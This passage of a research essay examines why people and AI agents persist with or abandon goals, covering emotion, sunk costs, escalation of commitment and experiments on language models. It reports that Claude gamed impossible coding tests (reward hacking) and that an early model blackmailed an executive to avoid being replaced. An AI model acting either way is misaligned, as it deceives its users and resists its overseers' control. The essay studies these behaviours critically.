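On this account, a bad feeling interrupts the work and makes people ask whether they can still close the gap. Those who expect to succeed try harder, and those who expect to fail feel an impulse to withdraw, so the feeling does not by itself make anyone quit. In the stopping rule, the feeling prompts a person to check s, the belief that the task is solvable.

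Good feelings should also reduce effort, because people who are ahead of schedule should ease off. Thürmer, Scheier and Carver tested this in *On the mechanics of goal striving*, using experiments with two goals. Participants who were progressing faster than needed on one goal then did worse on it and better on the other. The first experiment showed that positive feedback improved their mood, and the second showed that mood partly caused the change in performance.

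The evidence on negative feelings is more mixed. *Explaining the self‐regulatory role of affect in identity theory* cites studies in which they reduced effort, encouraged procrastination and went with less persistence, which counts against the idea that feeling bad about a shortfall spurs people to fix it. But *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,421 results from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals and found no clear link between mood and quitting. Unpleasant feelings correlated with giving up a goal at r = −0.10 (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.09), so the data fit a weak link in either direction.

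Giving up did correlate with what psychologists call an action crisis (r = 0.36), in which obstacles pile up and the person becomes dejected about the goal and starts weighing whether to go on. It also correlated with negative feedback about whether the goal suited the person (r = 0.45, from only three studies). Riddell and colleagues suggest that bad feelings may act indirectly, by prompting people to weigh costs and benefits. That broadly fits Carver and Scheier, but it means we can predict little about whether someone will quit from knowing that they are upset.

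The average may also hide emotions that have opposite effects. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, work from theories that treat each emotion as a response to a particular state of a goal, and argue that boredom is one of these emotions.

| State of mind | Situation | What it pushes a person to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, frustration | Something blocks the goal, but it is still within reach | Act to attain it |
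| Sadness | The goal is lost | In extreme cases, take up another goal |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the goal | Avoid the threat |
| Boredom | The goal no longer stirs much feeling | Look for a different goal |
| Apathy | The person feels helpless | Nothing, not even looking for alternatives |

One of their examples is a driver in a traffic jam, who is angry at first because the traffic is blocking a definite goal. The anger then turns to boredom, and the driver starts staring at the wreck by the side of the road.

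Boredom could break a loop without any judgement that the task is impossible. *Getting trapped in a dead end?* describes how the current goal loses value relative to others while the cost of sticking with it rises. In the stopping rule, V falls or c rises while s stays the same. A person running a sixth near-identical search would probably get bored before working out that the odds were hopeless. The evidence for this is thin, though. Bench and Lench found 510 articles on the effects of happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger, but only 12 that reported experiments on the effects of boredom. Most research on individual differences measures how prone people are to boredom, which may not predict what they do when bored.

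### When giving up is good for people

Quitting can also benefit the person who quits. *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues, 2003) reports three questionnaire studies of goal disengagement, defined as withdrawing both effort and commitment. Someone who has stopped writing a novel but still broods about it has withdrawn the effort but not the commitment.

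The first study asked 115 students how easily they let go of goals they had to abandon and how readily they took up new ones. Students who let go easily reported less stress, fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems and a stronger sense of control over their lives. Taking up new goals was more strongly associated with all three, and was the only one of the two associated with a sense of purpose.

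The third study involved 45 parents, 20 of whom had a child in treatment for cancer. Among those 20, parents who found it easier to let go had fewer symptoms of depression (standardised coefficient −0.46). Among the parents of healthy children, there was almost no relationship (−0.07). With so few people, the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant.

But in the second study, of 120 adults in Montreal, participants aged 55 and over who gave up goals easily and had trouble finding new ones had particularly low emotional well-being. Wrosch and colleagues suggest that such people might be better off staying committed to an unattainable goal than having nothing to pursue.

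All three studies questioned people only once, so the causation could run the other way, with contented people finding it easier to let go. Riddell and colleagues found that disengagement went with slightly less distress (r = −0.12, or about 1.4 percent of the variation) but not with more well-being. The link with distress was the same size when they counted only experiments and studies that followed people over time. Finding new goals went with both less distress and more well-being.

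### The "desperate" pattern in Claude

A model's writing "I'm frustrated" shows only that it can produce the sentence. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to the word. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers were looking for functional emotions, meaning internal representations of emotions that change a model's behaviour, with no claim that the model feels anything. In *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, published in The Transmitter, Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to our use of "memory". A person who remembers something has an experience, while a laptop's memory is only a capacity to store and retrieve information, and nobody is confused when we use the same word for both.

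The team began with 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion, then fed the stories back into it and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The activation pattern characteristic of each emotion's stories became that emotion's vector. Researchers can measure how strongly a vector is present at any point in a text. They can also strengthen or weaken it while the model runs, which is called steering.

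The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose approached life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The experiment closest to human frustration used coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After further failures, the model found that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut. If every list were evenly spaced, for example, a program could multiply the average of the first and last numbers by the length of the list. The shortcut passed the tests but did not solve the general problem. Developers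 call this reward hacking, earning the reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the tests passed. This looks much like Carver and Scheier's second loop, but the number of failures and the lack of progress increased together, so the vector could have been tracking either. A cleaner test would compare two transcripts that both end with six of ten tests passing, one that rose from two and one that fell from nine. If the vector tracks progress, it should be higher in the transcript that fell from nine.

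The vector's activation fell at the end even though the model still had not written a function that could sum any list in time, so the activation was following the test results and not the assignment. A student who has copied exam answers may feel the same relief.

To find out whether the vector caused the cheating, Anthropic steered the model across a set of similar impossible tasks. Strengthening "desperate" or weakening "calm" made cheating more common, while strengthening "calm" made it less common. Weakening "calm" also made the model's text visibly agitated, with outbursts in capital letters and musing about whether it was supposed to cheat. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical.

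Steering had similar effects in a test of blackmail. The model, playing an email assistant at a fictional company, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering toward "desperate" raised that rate, and steering toward "calm" lowered it. The released model rarely uses blackmail in these scenarios.

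### Cheating in place of stopping

Despair can lead both people and models to cheat. It can also make people quit, and a model that games the tests has quit too, since it has swapped the assigned problem for an easier one.

The stopping rule can accommodate this with one more quantity. Suppose that a shortcut is certain to earn V = 100 but carries a penalty m, which stands for whatever counts against cheating in the model's behaviour. The shortcut is then worth 100 − m. Since it is always available, another honest try is worth making only for the chance of avoiding the penalty, and the agent should keep trying honestly while

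belief × λ × m > c

When m is above 100, cheating is worth less than nothing and the original rule applies. With the earlier figures (even odds that the task is solvable, λ = 0.2 and a cost of 5 per try), the results are:

| Penalty m | Honest failures before changing course | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5 | Stops |
| 95 | 5 | Cheats |
| 60 | 2 | Cheats |
| 40 | 0 | Cheats |

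When the penalty drops from 120 to 95, the agent makes the same number of honest attempts but then takes a shortcut instead of stopping honestly. Lowering the penalty further makes it cheat sooner. Strengthening the "desperate" vector might act like a lower penalty, by weakening whatever normally holds the model back.

Steering towards "desperate" might also work more like human discouragement, by raising the cost of each try or lowering the belief that the task is solvable. If the penalty stays at 95 and the cost of each try rises from 5 to 8, the agent also cheats after two failures, and a lower belief has a similar effect. The rate of cheating therefore can't distinguish these explanations from a weaker reluctance to cheat. Tasks without a shortcut could, because the penalty makes no difference there. If steering made the model stop earlier on such tasks, it would be affecting the cost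 or the belief, as emotion does in theories of human quitting. If the model tried as long as before, the vector probably acts on the reluctance to cheat.

The vector does not always lead to misconduct. It became active late in a coding session, when the model noticed how much of its token budget it had used. According to The Transmitter, the model then reasoned that it needed to be efficient and continued with the remaining tasks. The models with context anxiety in the Tower of Hanoi experiments gave up over a similar worry, but those experiments did not measure emotion vectors.

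### How far the steering results reach

Researchers choose how strongly to steer a model, and the strength they choose may never occur in ordinary use. An effect at one strength also may not hold at another. For example, a moderate increase in "anger" made blackmail more common, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so destroyed its own leverage.

Two findings weaken this objection. The "desperate" vector rose in unsteered runs, and steering with "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects, so cheating is not simply a result of disturbing the network. Still, steering shows only that the vector can cause cheating, not that its natural rise does. One could test this by letting the model fail as usual while holding the vector at its level from the first attempt. If cheating fell, the natural rise would be responsible for some of it.

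A second difficulty is that the vectors may serve a different purpose from human emotions. On the accounts above, an emotion gives a person information about their own goals. Anthropic traces the vectors to the model's early training on human writing, where predicting what an angry customer or a guilty character does next requires some grasp of emotion. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant, and the researchers compare the model to a method actor whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance. A representation learned to predict human writing could respond to failure as a human emotion does but lead to different behavior, because desperate characters in fiction probably take drastic measures more often than stuck programmers do.

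The same vectors also represent other people's emotions. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first activated when the model read other characters' desperate emails, and only later while it worked out its own response. If an agent's transcript is full of messages from an exasperated user, high activation of a vector may therefore reflect the user's state.

Anthropic also found that the vectors are mostly local. They follow the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write and do not keep a lasting record of the model's state. Human moods persist, so someone who has spent the morning failing at one job may be short-tempered at the next, even if the two are unrelated. An agent that starts its next job with an empty transcript should show no such spillover. Putting an unrelated failure into the transcript would test whether text alone can produce the spillover.

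The pattern also depends partly on how the developer trains the model. Sonnet 4.5's later training made vectors such as "broody" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Other companies train their models differently, so their agents might respond to the same string of failures with a different mix of active vectors, or with much less activation.

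### After repeated failure

Users have begun to describe distress in agents that keep failing. Sawtell-Rickson wrote in *Desperation in LLMs* (April 2026) that agents "got desperate" when they continually failed at a task and the user kept pushing them. The observation fits Anthropic's experiments, but it cannot separate the effect of failure from that of the user's pressure. It is also one person's impression, formed after reading about the "desperate" vector.

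Visible distress is a poor guide, since the steered model could cheat while its reasoning sounded calm. A model may also produce anxious phrases because they fit the transcript, then keep working as before. Anyone studying the question would need to record the vectors as well as the text.

They would also need to sort what the agent does next into at least four outcomes: it can stop and admit failure, repeat what it has already tried, switch to a new legitimate method, or take a shortcut. Anthropic measured only shortcuts in its coding tasks. When "calm" reduced cheating, the model might have admitted defeat more often or spent longer on hopeless attempts, which are very different results for a user paying by the token. Agents can get stuck repeating themselves, as some did when they kept retrying installations after Zeng and colleagues cut off their internet access, but nobody recorded whether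 anything like desperation was rising at the time.

If the "desperate" signal works as theories of human emotion say anger does, it should produce more effort and more new methods while a solution still seems possible. If it works like the despair that follows a lost goal, it should produce more honest stops, especially when the transcript contains good evidence that the task is impossible. If it produced shortcuts wherever they were available, regardless of the evidence, it would not closely resemble either emotion.

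### Feeling and relief

None of these experiments shows that Claude feels anything, and Anthropic says so explicitly. Whether an agent feels anything hardly matters for predicting when it will quit, because a representation can change its behaviour either way.

Whether an agent has feelings matters when applying the finding that giving up can be good for people. Wrosch and colleagues expect disengagement to help people in two ways, by sparing them the distress of repeated failure and by freeing time and energy for something else. The second benefit has a counterpart in agents, because stopping one frees money and computing power for its user. The first applies only if the agent was distressed. Saving the user's money is a good reason for a developer to teach an agent to abandon hopeless tasks, whether or not the agent has feelings.

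Agents also have little control over whether they get new goals, which did more for people's well-being than letting go of old ones. A person who gives up on one ambition can look for another, but an agent usually has to wait for the user or the harness to supply one.

<!-- Note for the editor: this section does not use S2. The researcher asked you to check whether the refusal of the arXiv copy ("not to be used", do not look elsewhere) also covers that page, and I saw no answer. The account of the Anthropic study rests on S1 and S6, which give the direction of the effects on cheating but no percentages. -->

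## Sunk costs and self-justification

Giving up a goal also means accepting that whatever one has put into it is gone. In late 1981, when the US Congress was about to review funding for a canal, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton argued that stopping after investing $1.1 billion would be an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' money. But that money was gone whether or not the work continued, so the question for Congress was whether the finished canal would be worth the money still to be spent.

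Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote the senator as an example of the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue because of what one has already spent. Escalation of commitment is a broader term for investing further in a failing course of action one has already chosen. One possible motive is self-justification, the wish to show oneself or others that the earlier choice was right.

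Escalation and the sunk-cost effect can occur separately. A manager who puts more money into a failing product because they wrongly expect the market to recover is escalating, but past spending may not have influenced the decision. A subscriber who goes to more plays because the season ticket was expensive shows the sunk-cost effect, though nothing is failing. An agent's transcript can show escalation, since a reader can count the attempts, but it doesn't show whether the agent continued because of what it had spent or because it had made the choice itself.

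### Money already spent

Past spending has no place in the stopping rule, which counts failures but not what they cost. A person with a sunk-cost bias would behave as if the rule had an extra term:

belief × λ × V + k × (amount spent so far) > c

Here k is the weight on past spending, and it is zero for someone who ignores sunk costs. With the earlier figures (V = 100, λ = 0.2, even odds that the task is solvable and a cost of 5 per try), a small weight has a large effect:

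| Weight on past spending (k) | Failures before quitting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 8 |
| 0.1 | Never quits |

In the last row, the left side of the rule falls from 10 to about 6.9 over the first nine failures and then rises, so it never reaches the cost of 5. From the tenth failure on, each one adds more to the pull of past spending than it takes away from the hope of success, so quitting gets harder as the case for it gets stronger. The extra term is also hard to apply to agents. If an agent behaves as if each try were free, the amount spent so far is zero however long it has worked, so the extra term is zero too.

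Arkes and Blumer tested for the sunk cost effect among season ticket buyers at Ohio University's theatre. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket to pay the normal $15 or to get a discount of $2 or $7. They excluded six people who were buying as couples and counted the tickets that the rest used. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, and the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

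The buyers were spending their own money, which makes this better evidence than most questionnaires. But there were only 54 of them, and the differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. The effect also seems to fade after about six months.

A second experiment produced a much larger effect. Students imagined being president of an airline that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a rival began selling one that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining 10 percent of the money to finish the plane. Another group read that an employee had suggested spending the company's last $1 million of research funds on such a plane, with the rival's plane already on the market. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

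The two stories differ in more than past spending. In the first, $1 million buys a plane that cost $10 million to develop, while in the second it buys a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer ran the second story again with a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 students agreed, but this version also asked for ten times as much money. No version let students finish a $10 million plane for $1 million without having paid for the rest, as a company might if it took over a nearly complete design from a bankrupt competitor. Some of the 41 may have thought that $1 million was a good price for the plane. Past work often makes a project easier to finish, which is a sensible reason to continue. An agent that has fixed nine of ten errors should usually go on to the tenth.

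The students with money in the project were also more hopeful. They put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, while those with nothing invested put it at 34. If the spending caused that difference, the sunk-cost effect works partly by making people more confident that the project will succeed, and would need no separate term in the rule. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the decision or followed from it.

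One of their other results casts doubt on the effect. Students imagined that they had bought nonrefundable $100 and $50 ski trips for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. In a later version of the scenario, students had won a free trip to their choice of the same two destinations, and again expected to prefer the cheaper one. Of 86 students, 44 chose the $100 trip. These students had spent nothing, so sunk costs can't explain their choice. Some may have taken a high price as a sign of quality.

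### Why people count it

Arkes and Blumer's explanation for the sunk cost effect is that people hate to appear wasteful. Students who had bought two identical ready meals, one for $3 and one for $5, had to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 of 89 kept the $5 meal and only 2 kept the $3 meal.

Fear of waste can also prevent spending, so the sunk cost effect isn't simply a preference for continuing. In another story, the owner of a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's superior press for $10,000. When the owner had just bought new delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When the owner had just bought a new press, only 43 of 81 did, although the competitor's press was a similar improvement in both versions.

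The economist Richard Thaler explains the sunk cost effect using prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose a man has a ticket to a football game and a blizzard begins. A loss of x dollars hurts him by √x, sitting through the blizzard is as bad as losing $4, and the game is worth 2 units of enjoyment. If the ticket was free, going is worth 2 − √4 = 0, and he doesn't mind whether he goes. If he paid $12, staying at home is worth −√12, or about −3.5, and going is worth 2 − √16 = −2, so he goes, because the blizzard hurts less on top of the $12 loss than it would alone.

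This explanation requires only that the man treat the $12 as a loss that is still open when he decides. He needs neither pride nor an audience. In principle, a model could do something similar if its transcript showed a running bill and training had given it a comparable response to losses. Explaining the choice as self-justification requires more.

### Standing by one's own choice

The best-known evidence for self-justification comes from *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. He had 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois make financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some were responsible for an earlier investment decision and some were not, and the investment had turned out either well or badly. To strengthen the sense of responsibility, Staw had participants write their names on each page of the case materials. Those responsible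 for a failed investment committed the most new money to it.

The finding has not replicated well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek et al., 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation, because participants gave more to the more promising project. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found "partial support" for Staw's result. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports that almost no experiment has tested responsibility and self-justification with real consequences for the participants.

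Arkes and Blumer's experiments provide some evidence that responsibility matters to the sunk cost effect, and a good deal of evidence that it isn't necessary. When students imagined being president of the company, 41 of 48 said it should finish the plane. When they only gave an opinion about "Acme Airlines", 37 of 58 said it should finish the plane, but only 2 of 37 said it should start such a plane from nothing. Most of the effect remained when the student was not responsible for the decision.

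The broader literature gives more weight to what people have already spent. In a 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, Sleesman and colleagues found strong evidence that people tend to escalate more when they have spent more time and money. According to Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, Sleesman and colleagues also found that people who escalate tend to care more about their reputation, but concluded that researchers had neglected social causes in favour of psychological ones.

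Self-justification as Staw understood it therefore has only moderate support even in people. To show anything similar, an agent would need three things that people have: a self that lasts from the choice to its consequences, a reputation that the choice can damage, and discomfort at having been wrong.

### A lasting self

Someone who championed a project last year and hears this year that it failed is still the same person. A model that starts a new session has only what the harness sends it. If the harness saves notes between sessions, the model may read that it chose the project, but it would read the same words if another agent had written them or the user had made them up.

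Within the text, a "self" amounts to a label on a past decision. Researchers can test whether the label matters by telling the model either that it made the decision or that someone else did. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, did this with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, as part of four studies totaling 6,500 trials.

The model played a financial executive in a version of Staw's experiment. In half of the 2,000 trials in this study, it chose which of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, would receive $10 million for research. Five years later in the story, it had to divide another $20 million between them. In the other half, a predecessor had made the original choice. These are the average amounts, out of $20 million, that went to the division that had received the first investment:

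| Who made the first investment | After failure | After success |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

People in Staw's experiment gave the most money to a failing division they had chosen themselves, whereas the model gave the least in that case (top left cell). It cut support for a failing division regardless of who had chosen it, and cut slightly more when it had made the choice itself. The division's performance affected the amount far more than who had chosen it.

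The comparison doesn't show that responsibility makes models more cautious. The prompt also told the responsible model that senior managers were watching it closely and that its job depended on sound judgment, which could have encouraged caution whether or not the model had made the first choice. The responsible model also picked its own division, while the researchers assigned the predecessor's at random. If o4-mini usually picked the same division, the two rows contain different mixtures of divisions, which alone could produce a gap of half a million dollars.

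Białek and colleagues' participants, like o4-mini, gave more to the more promising project. Staw's students behaved differently, but it is not clear how typical they were.

Barkett and colleagues also cast the model as a consultant to a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. When that investment had failed and the vice-president wanted to put more into the same division, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials. The other results are difficult to interpret. When the vice-president proposed moving money away from the failed division, the reported rate of support was 12.6 percent, but the paper describes this figure in some places as support for the proposal and in others as support for escalation. If it means support for the proposal, the model was reluctant to back the vice-president on either plan, and the zero is weaker evidence that it resists escalation.

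A single reminder that "you chose this" is a mild version of ownership. A working agent may make hundreds of choices in one run, all still in its transcript when failures appear, so being identified as the one who chose could matter more there than in a two-question story.

### A reputation to protect

People who stand by a failing choice may earn more trust from others. In one of Dorison and colleagues' experiments, 429 people read about a chief executive who had learned that a competitor's product was better than the one the company had nearly finished. They rated the executive higher on integrity and benevolence when the executive finished the product anyway than when the executive cut the company's losses. In another experiment, with 602 people, participants entrusted 29 percent more money to a partner who had chosen to carry on. The trust had some basis, since people who chose to carry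 on later returned 15 percent more money to their partners.

A model has little to gain in this way. Its next user will not know that it abandoned a project, and it cannot build a reputation for persistence across sessions. The company that made it has a reputation, but that is the company's concern, just as the computing bill is the user's.

That doesn't rule out the behaviour, because people seem to escalate even without an audience. In their last experiment, with 1,589 participants, Dorison and colleagues told some people that their partner would see whether they escalated, and told others that nobody would. Both groups escalated about equally often (odds ratio 1.05, 95 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). The researchers suggest that people have already absorbed how others would judge them. If so, part of what looks like concern for reputation is habit, which a model might learn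 from human writing without having a reputation.

Barkett and colleagues did give their model a kind of audience by having two copies of o4-mini exchange three rounds of messages before deciding how to invest after a failure. The pairs escalated in 46.2 percent of 249 trials when the prompt described them as a vice-president who would decide and an assistant who would advise, and in 99.2 percent of 251 trials when it described them as peers who would decide together. The single model had given the failing division less than a quarter of the money.

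If that result holds up, it matters for anyone who expects agents to correct one another's mistakes. But every trial involved a failed investment, so we can't tell whether the peers favoured a failing division or whether two copies that must agree tend to give most of the money to one division. The second explanation is plausible because the gap between the two divisions' allocations averaged $12.7 million out of $20 million.

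The reported numbers also conflict. The paper gives 46.2 and 99.2 percent both as the escalation rates in the two set-ups and as the average shares of money going to Consumer Products, but it gives an overall share of 48.7 percent. Two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would have an overall share of about 73 percent. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and until somebody repeats the study, the 99.2 percent should carry little weight.

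Even a correct figure would not show that the copies were protecting their standing with each other. Each copy reads the other's messages, and because both have the same weights, the same arguments are likely to persuade them. One copy's opening suggestion could therefore become a shared decision even if neither had any standing to protect. Researchers could test this by giving one copy a prepared opening message that recommends cutting the failing division. If the pair then cut it, agreement with the first suggestion would explain the result better than commitment to the original choice.

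### Discomfort at being wrong

Self-justification also requires an unpleasant feeling that further investment relieves. Anthropic's work on Claude showed that a representation of desperation can rise with repeated failures and change what a model does, so a functional counterpart to this discomfort isn't absurd. Researchers could record such representations while a model reads that an investment has failed, telling it in half of the trials that it made the investment and in the rest that a predecessor did. A counterpart to discomfort should be stronger when the model is told that it made the investment, and suppressing it should reduce further investment. Nobody has reported running this experiment.

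Barkett and colleagues wrote the discomfort into the prompt instead. In their last study, o4-mini played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a competing one was gaining. The character had stock options that depended on the failing division, a job and reputation at risk, a divorce under way, and a child's college education to pay for. The model then divided $50 million between the two divisions. It gave the failing one 68.95 percent on average, and at least 60 percent in 97.45 percent of the 2,000 trials.

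Barkett and colleagues conclude that identity and personal pressure can bring out escalation in a model that otherwise avoids it. But we would also expect this result from a model that understood the role it was given. The prompt described a leader confronting sunk costs, whose money and legacy depended on one division and who had to make a decision that would shape his future. A novelist asked to continue the scene might well have him back the division. Because of his stock options, backing it might even have been in his interest, in which case the choice was selfish but not necessarily a mistake.

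Barkett and colleagues compare their results with an even split. They had no comparison group in which the character had the same financial data but no divorce, no stock options and no history with the division, so the study cannot show which of these factors mattered, or whether any did.

The 2,000 trials also produced mostly a few answers, repeated many times. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 percent, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60 percent, so at least a quarter of the trials must have produced the first figure and about a quarter the second. The statistical tests treat these answers as independent decisions and so overstate how certain the result is.

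The study does show that a prompt can give a model a character with a past, a reputation and something to lose, which the model itself lacks, and that the model's answers follow from them. So a company that gives its agents elaborate personalities, careers and loyalties may get some of the behaviour that goes with them. An agent whose prompt only lists the errors to fix has no such character to play, unless its own transcript supplies one.

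### Sunk costs without a story

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, compared how often gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, continued a project with and without a sentence about money already invested. Bose puts the difference in humans at about 35 percentage points. For the model, it was zero in nine of the twelve conditions and at most 1.9 points in the other three, which is about three answers in 160.

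Language models have read about the psychology experiments used to test them, so a model might reproduce a human bias because it recognises the study and knows how participants usually behave. To address this, Bose told the model which effect was being tested in half of the conditions and described the task as routine in the other half. Half of all the conditions used the textbook version of the story, and half used an equivalent with invented content. Some prompts also described the model as agreeable or as sceptical.

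This made a large difference for other biases. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a person sees lines of clearly different lengths and hears several others, secretly working with the experimenter, all give the same wrong answer about which ones match. About a third of participants go along with them. With no personality in the prompt, gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described the task as routine. When the prompt named the experiment, it conformed in 83.3 percent of trials on the textbook version and 39.2 percent on the invented one. In some of these answers it stated the correct length and then said it would follow the group. Another open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, conformed in 46.2 percent of trials when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, but in only 3.8 percent with invented content, which suggests it was recalling the original study.

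When a prompt names an experiment, a model may act out the expected result, so a study that finds a human bias without checking for this is weak evidence that the model has the bias. But gpt-oss-120B did not show the sunk cost effect even when the prompt named it.

One reason may be that textbooks teach readers to ignore sunk costs. For people, knowing the lesson isn't enough. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester, and about a third chose the $100 trip, as did about a third of psychology students who had never taken economics. A model trained on the same textbooks might apply the lesson more reliably, at least when a question looks like an exercise.

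Bose suggests that pride, loss aversion and anticipated regret may have no direct counterpart in such a test, but accepts that the experiment cannot show this. The wording of the stories is a simpler explanation. The model read that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If it abandoned the project almost every time, which seems likely, the test could not have detected a small bias. In the extended stopping rule, a weight of k = 0.02 changes the decision only when continuing is nearly worthwhile anyway. If someone's next try is worth 1 and costs 5, for example, the weight makes no difference when they have spent less than 200.

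Arkes and Blumer's aircraft story also described poor prospects, and most students still wanted to finish the plane. So those students and gpt-oss-120B probably do differ. The experiment doesn't show how far this difference extends to decisions where the options are more evenly matched, which is where a bias would do the most harm.

Older results on other models also point to a weak effect. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests covering 30 biases on 20 models, all now out of date. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment and 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The average score for status-quo bias across all the models was strongly negative, meaning that the models preferred change, while people prefer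 to leave things as they are. Bose also cites a 2026 study of eight models in which sunk-cost effects were weak or negligible.

Researchers could run a better experiment by describing a project that needs $1 million to finish and raising its chance of success in small steps from 5 to 60 percent, once with nothing spent and once with $9 million already spent, keeping everything else the same. If the model began to invest at 30 percent with nothing spent and at 22 percent with $9 million spent, the eight-point gap would measure its sunk-cost effect. People could answer the same questions for comparison. Changing who had spent the $9 million would then separate the effect of the spending from the effect of being responsible for it, which neither Bose nor Barkett and colleagues could do.

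## How the record of past attempts keeps agents stuck

The investment stories described the past in a sentence or two and asked for one decision. A working agent in effect rereads its whole transcript at every step, whereas a person who has spent a day on a wrong idea remembers it without going back over every line before each new thought. A failing approach can therefore keep influencing an agent even if the agent gives no weight to the effort already put into it.

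### Ten steps down a false trail

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether a transcript full of unproductive work makes an agent less likely to change direction. They generated 200 small collections of fictional documents, with invented names so that models could not answer from memory. One question asked which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. Four documents led to the answer through the delegation that supplied the curator. A false trail led through the organising committee to an unrelated company.

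In some runs, Xiao and Yu filled the agent's transcript with ten searches along the false trail. The agent had not made these searches, but the results were what the search tool would have returned. They then asked the agent to continue the investigation with up to 12 tool calls of its own. Other runs began with no history, or with ten searches for documents unrelated to either trail. This neutral history had the same layout as the dead-end history and was within 5 percent of its length. They counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

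With these three conditions, the total effect splits into two parts:

drop in switching = (no history − neutral history) + (neutral history − dead-end history)

Comparing agents that have no history with agents that have a neutral one measures the effects of any long transcript, such as weaker recall, and comparing the neutral history with the dead-end one then measures what the dead end adds.

Each of the nine models tested in all three conditions switched in every run without a history. Eight of them also switched in every run after a neutral history, so their whole drop in switching came from the dead end. The ninth, Alibaba's 80-billion-parameter open-weight model Qwen3-Next, switched in 87 percent of runs after a neutral history and 23.5 percent after a dead end. General load therefore explains 13 points of its 76.5-point drop, and the dead end explains the other 63.5.

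| Model | Switched after a neutral history | Switched after a dead end | Drop due to the dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 points |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 points |
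| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Eight of the nine models changed direction less often after a dead end, but seven of those eight still did so in more than four out of five runs. The exception was Qwen3-Next, which changed direction much less often even with only two dead-end steps in its history.

The measure counts an agent as not switching whether it kept following the false trail or took the company at the end of it for the answer and stopped. Some of the drop may therefore come from agents that stopped searching too early rather than from agents that persisted. The request to continue may also influence agents more after ten connected searches than after ten unrelated ones.

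### Whose dead end it was

Xiao and Yu also looked for the effect of responsibility that Staw had found in students. They turned the ten dead-end steps into a short list of notes and gave all the agents the same list, but told some that the notes recorded their own work so far and others that a previous assistant had written them. If agents needed to defend their own choices, they should have abandoned the approach more readily when the notes were attributed to another assistant.

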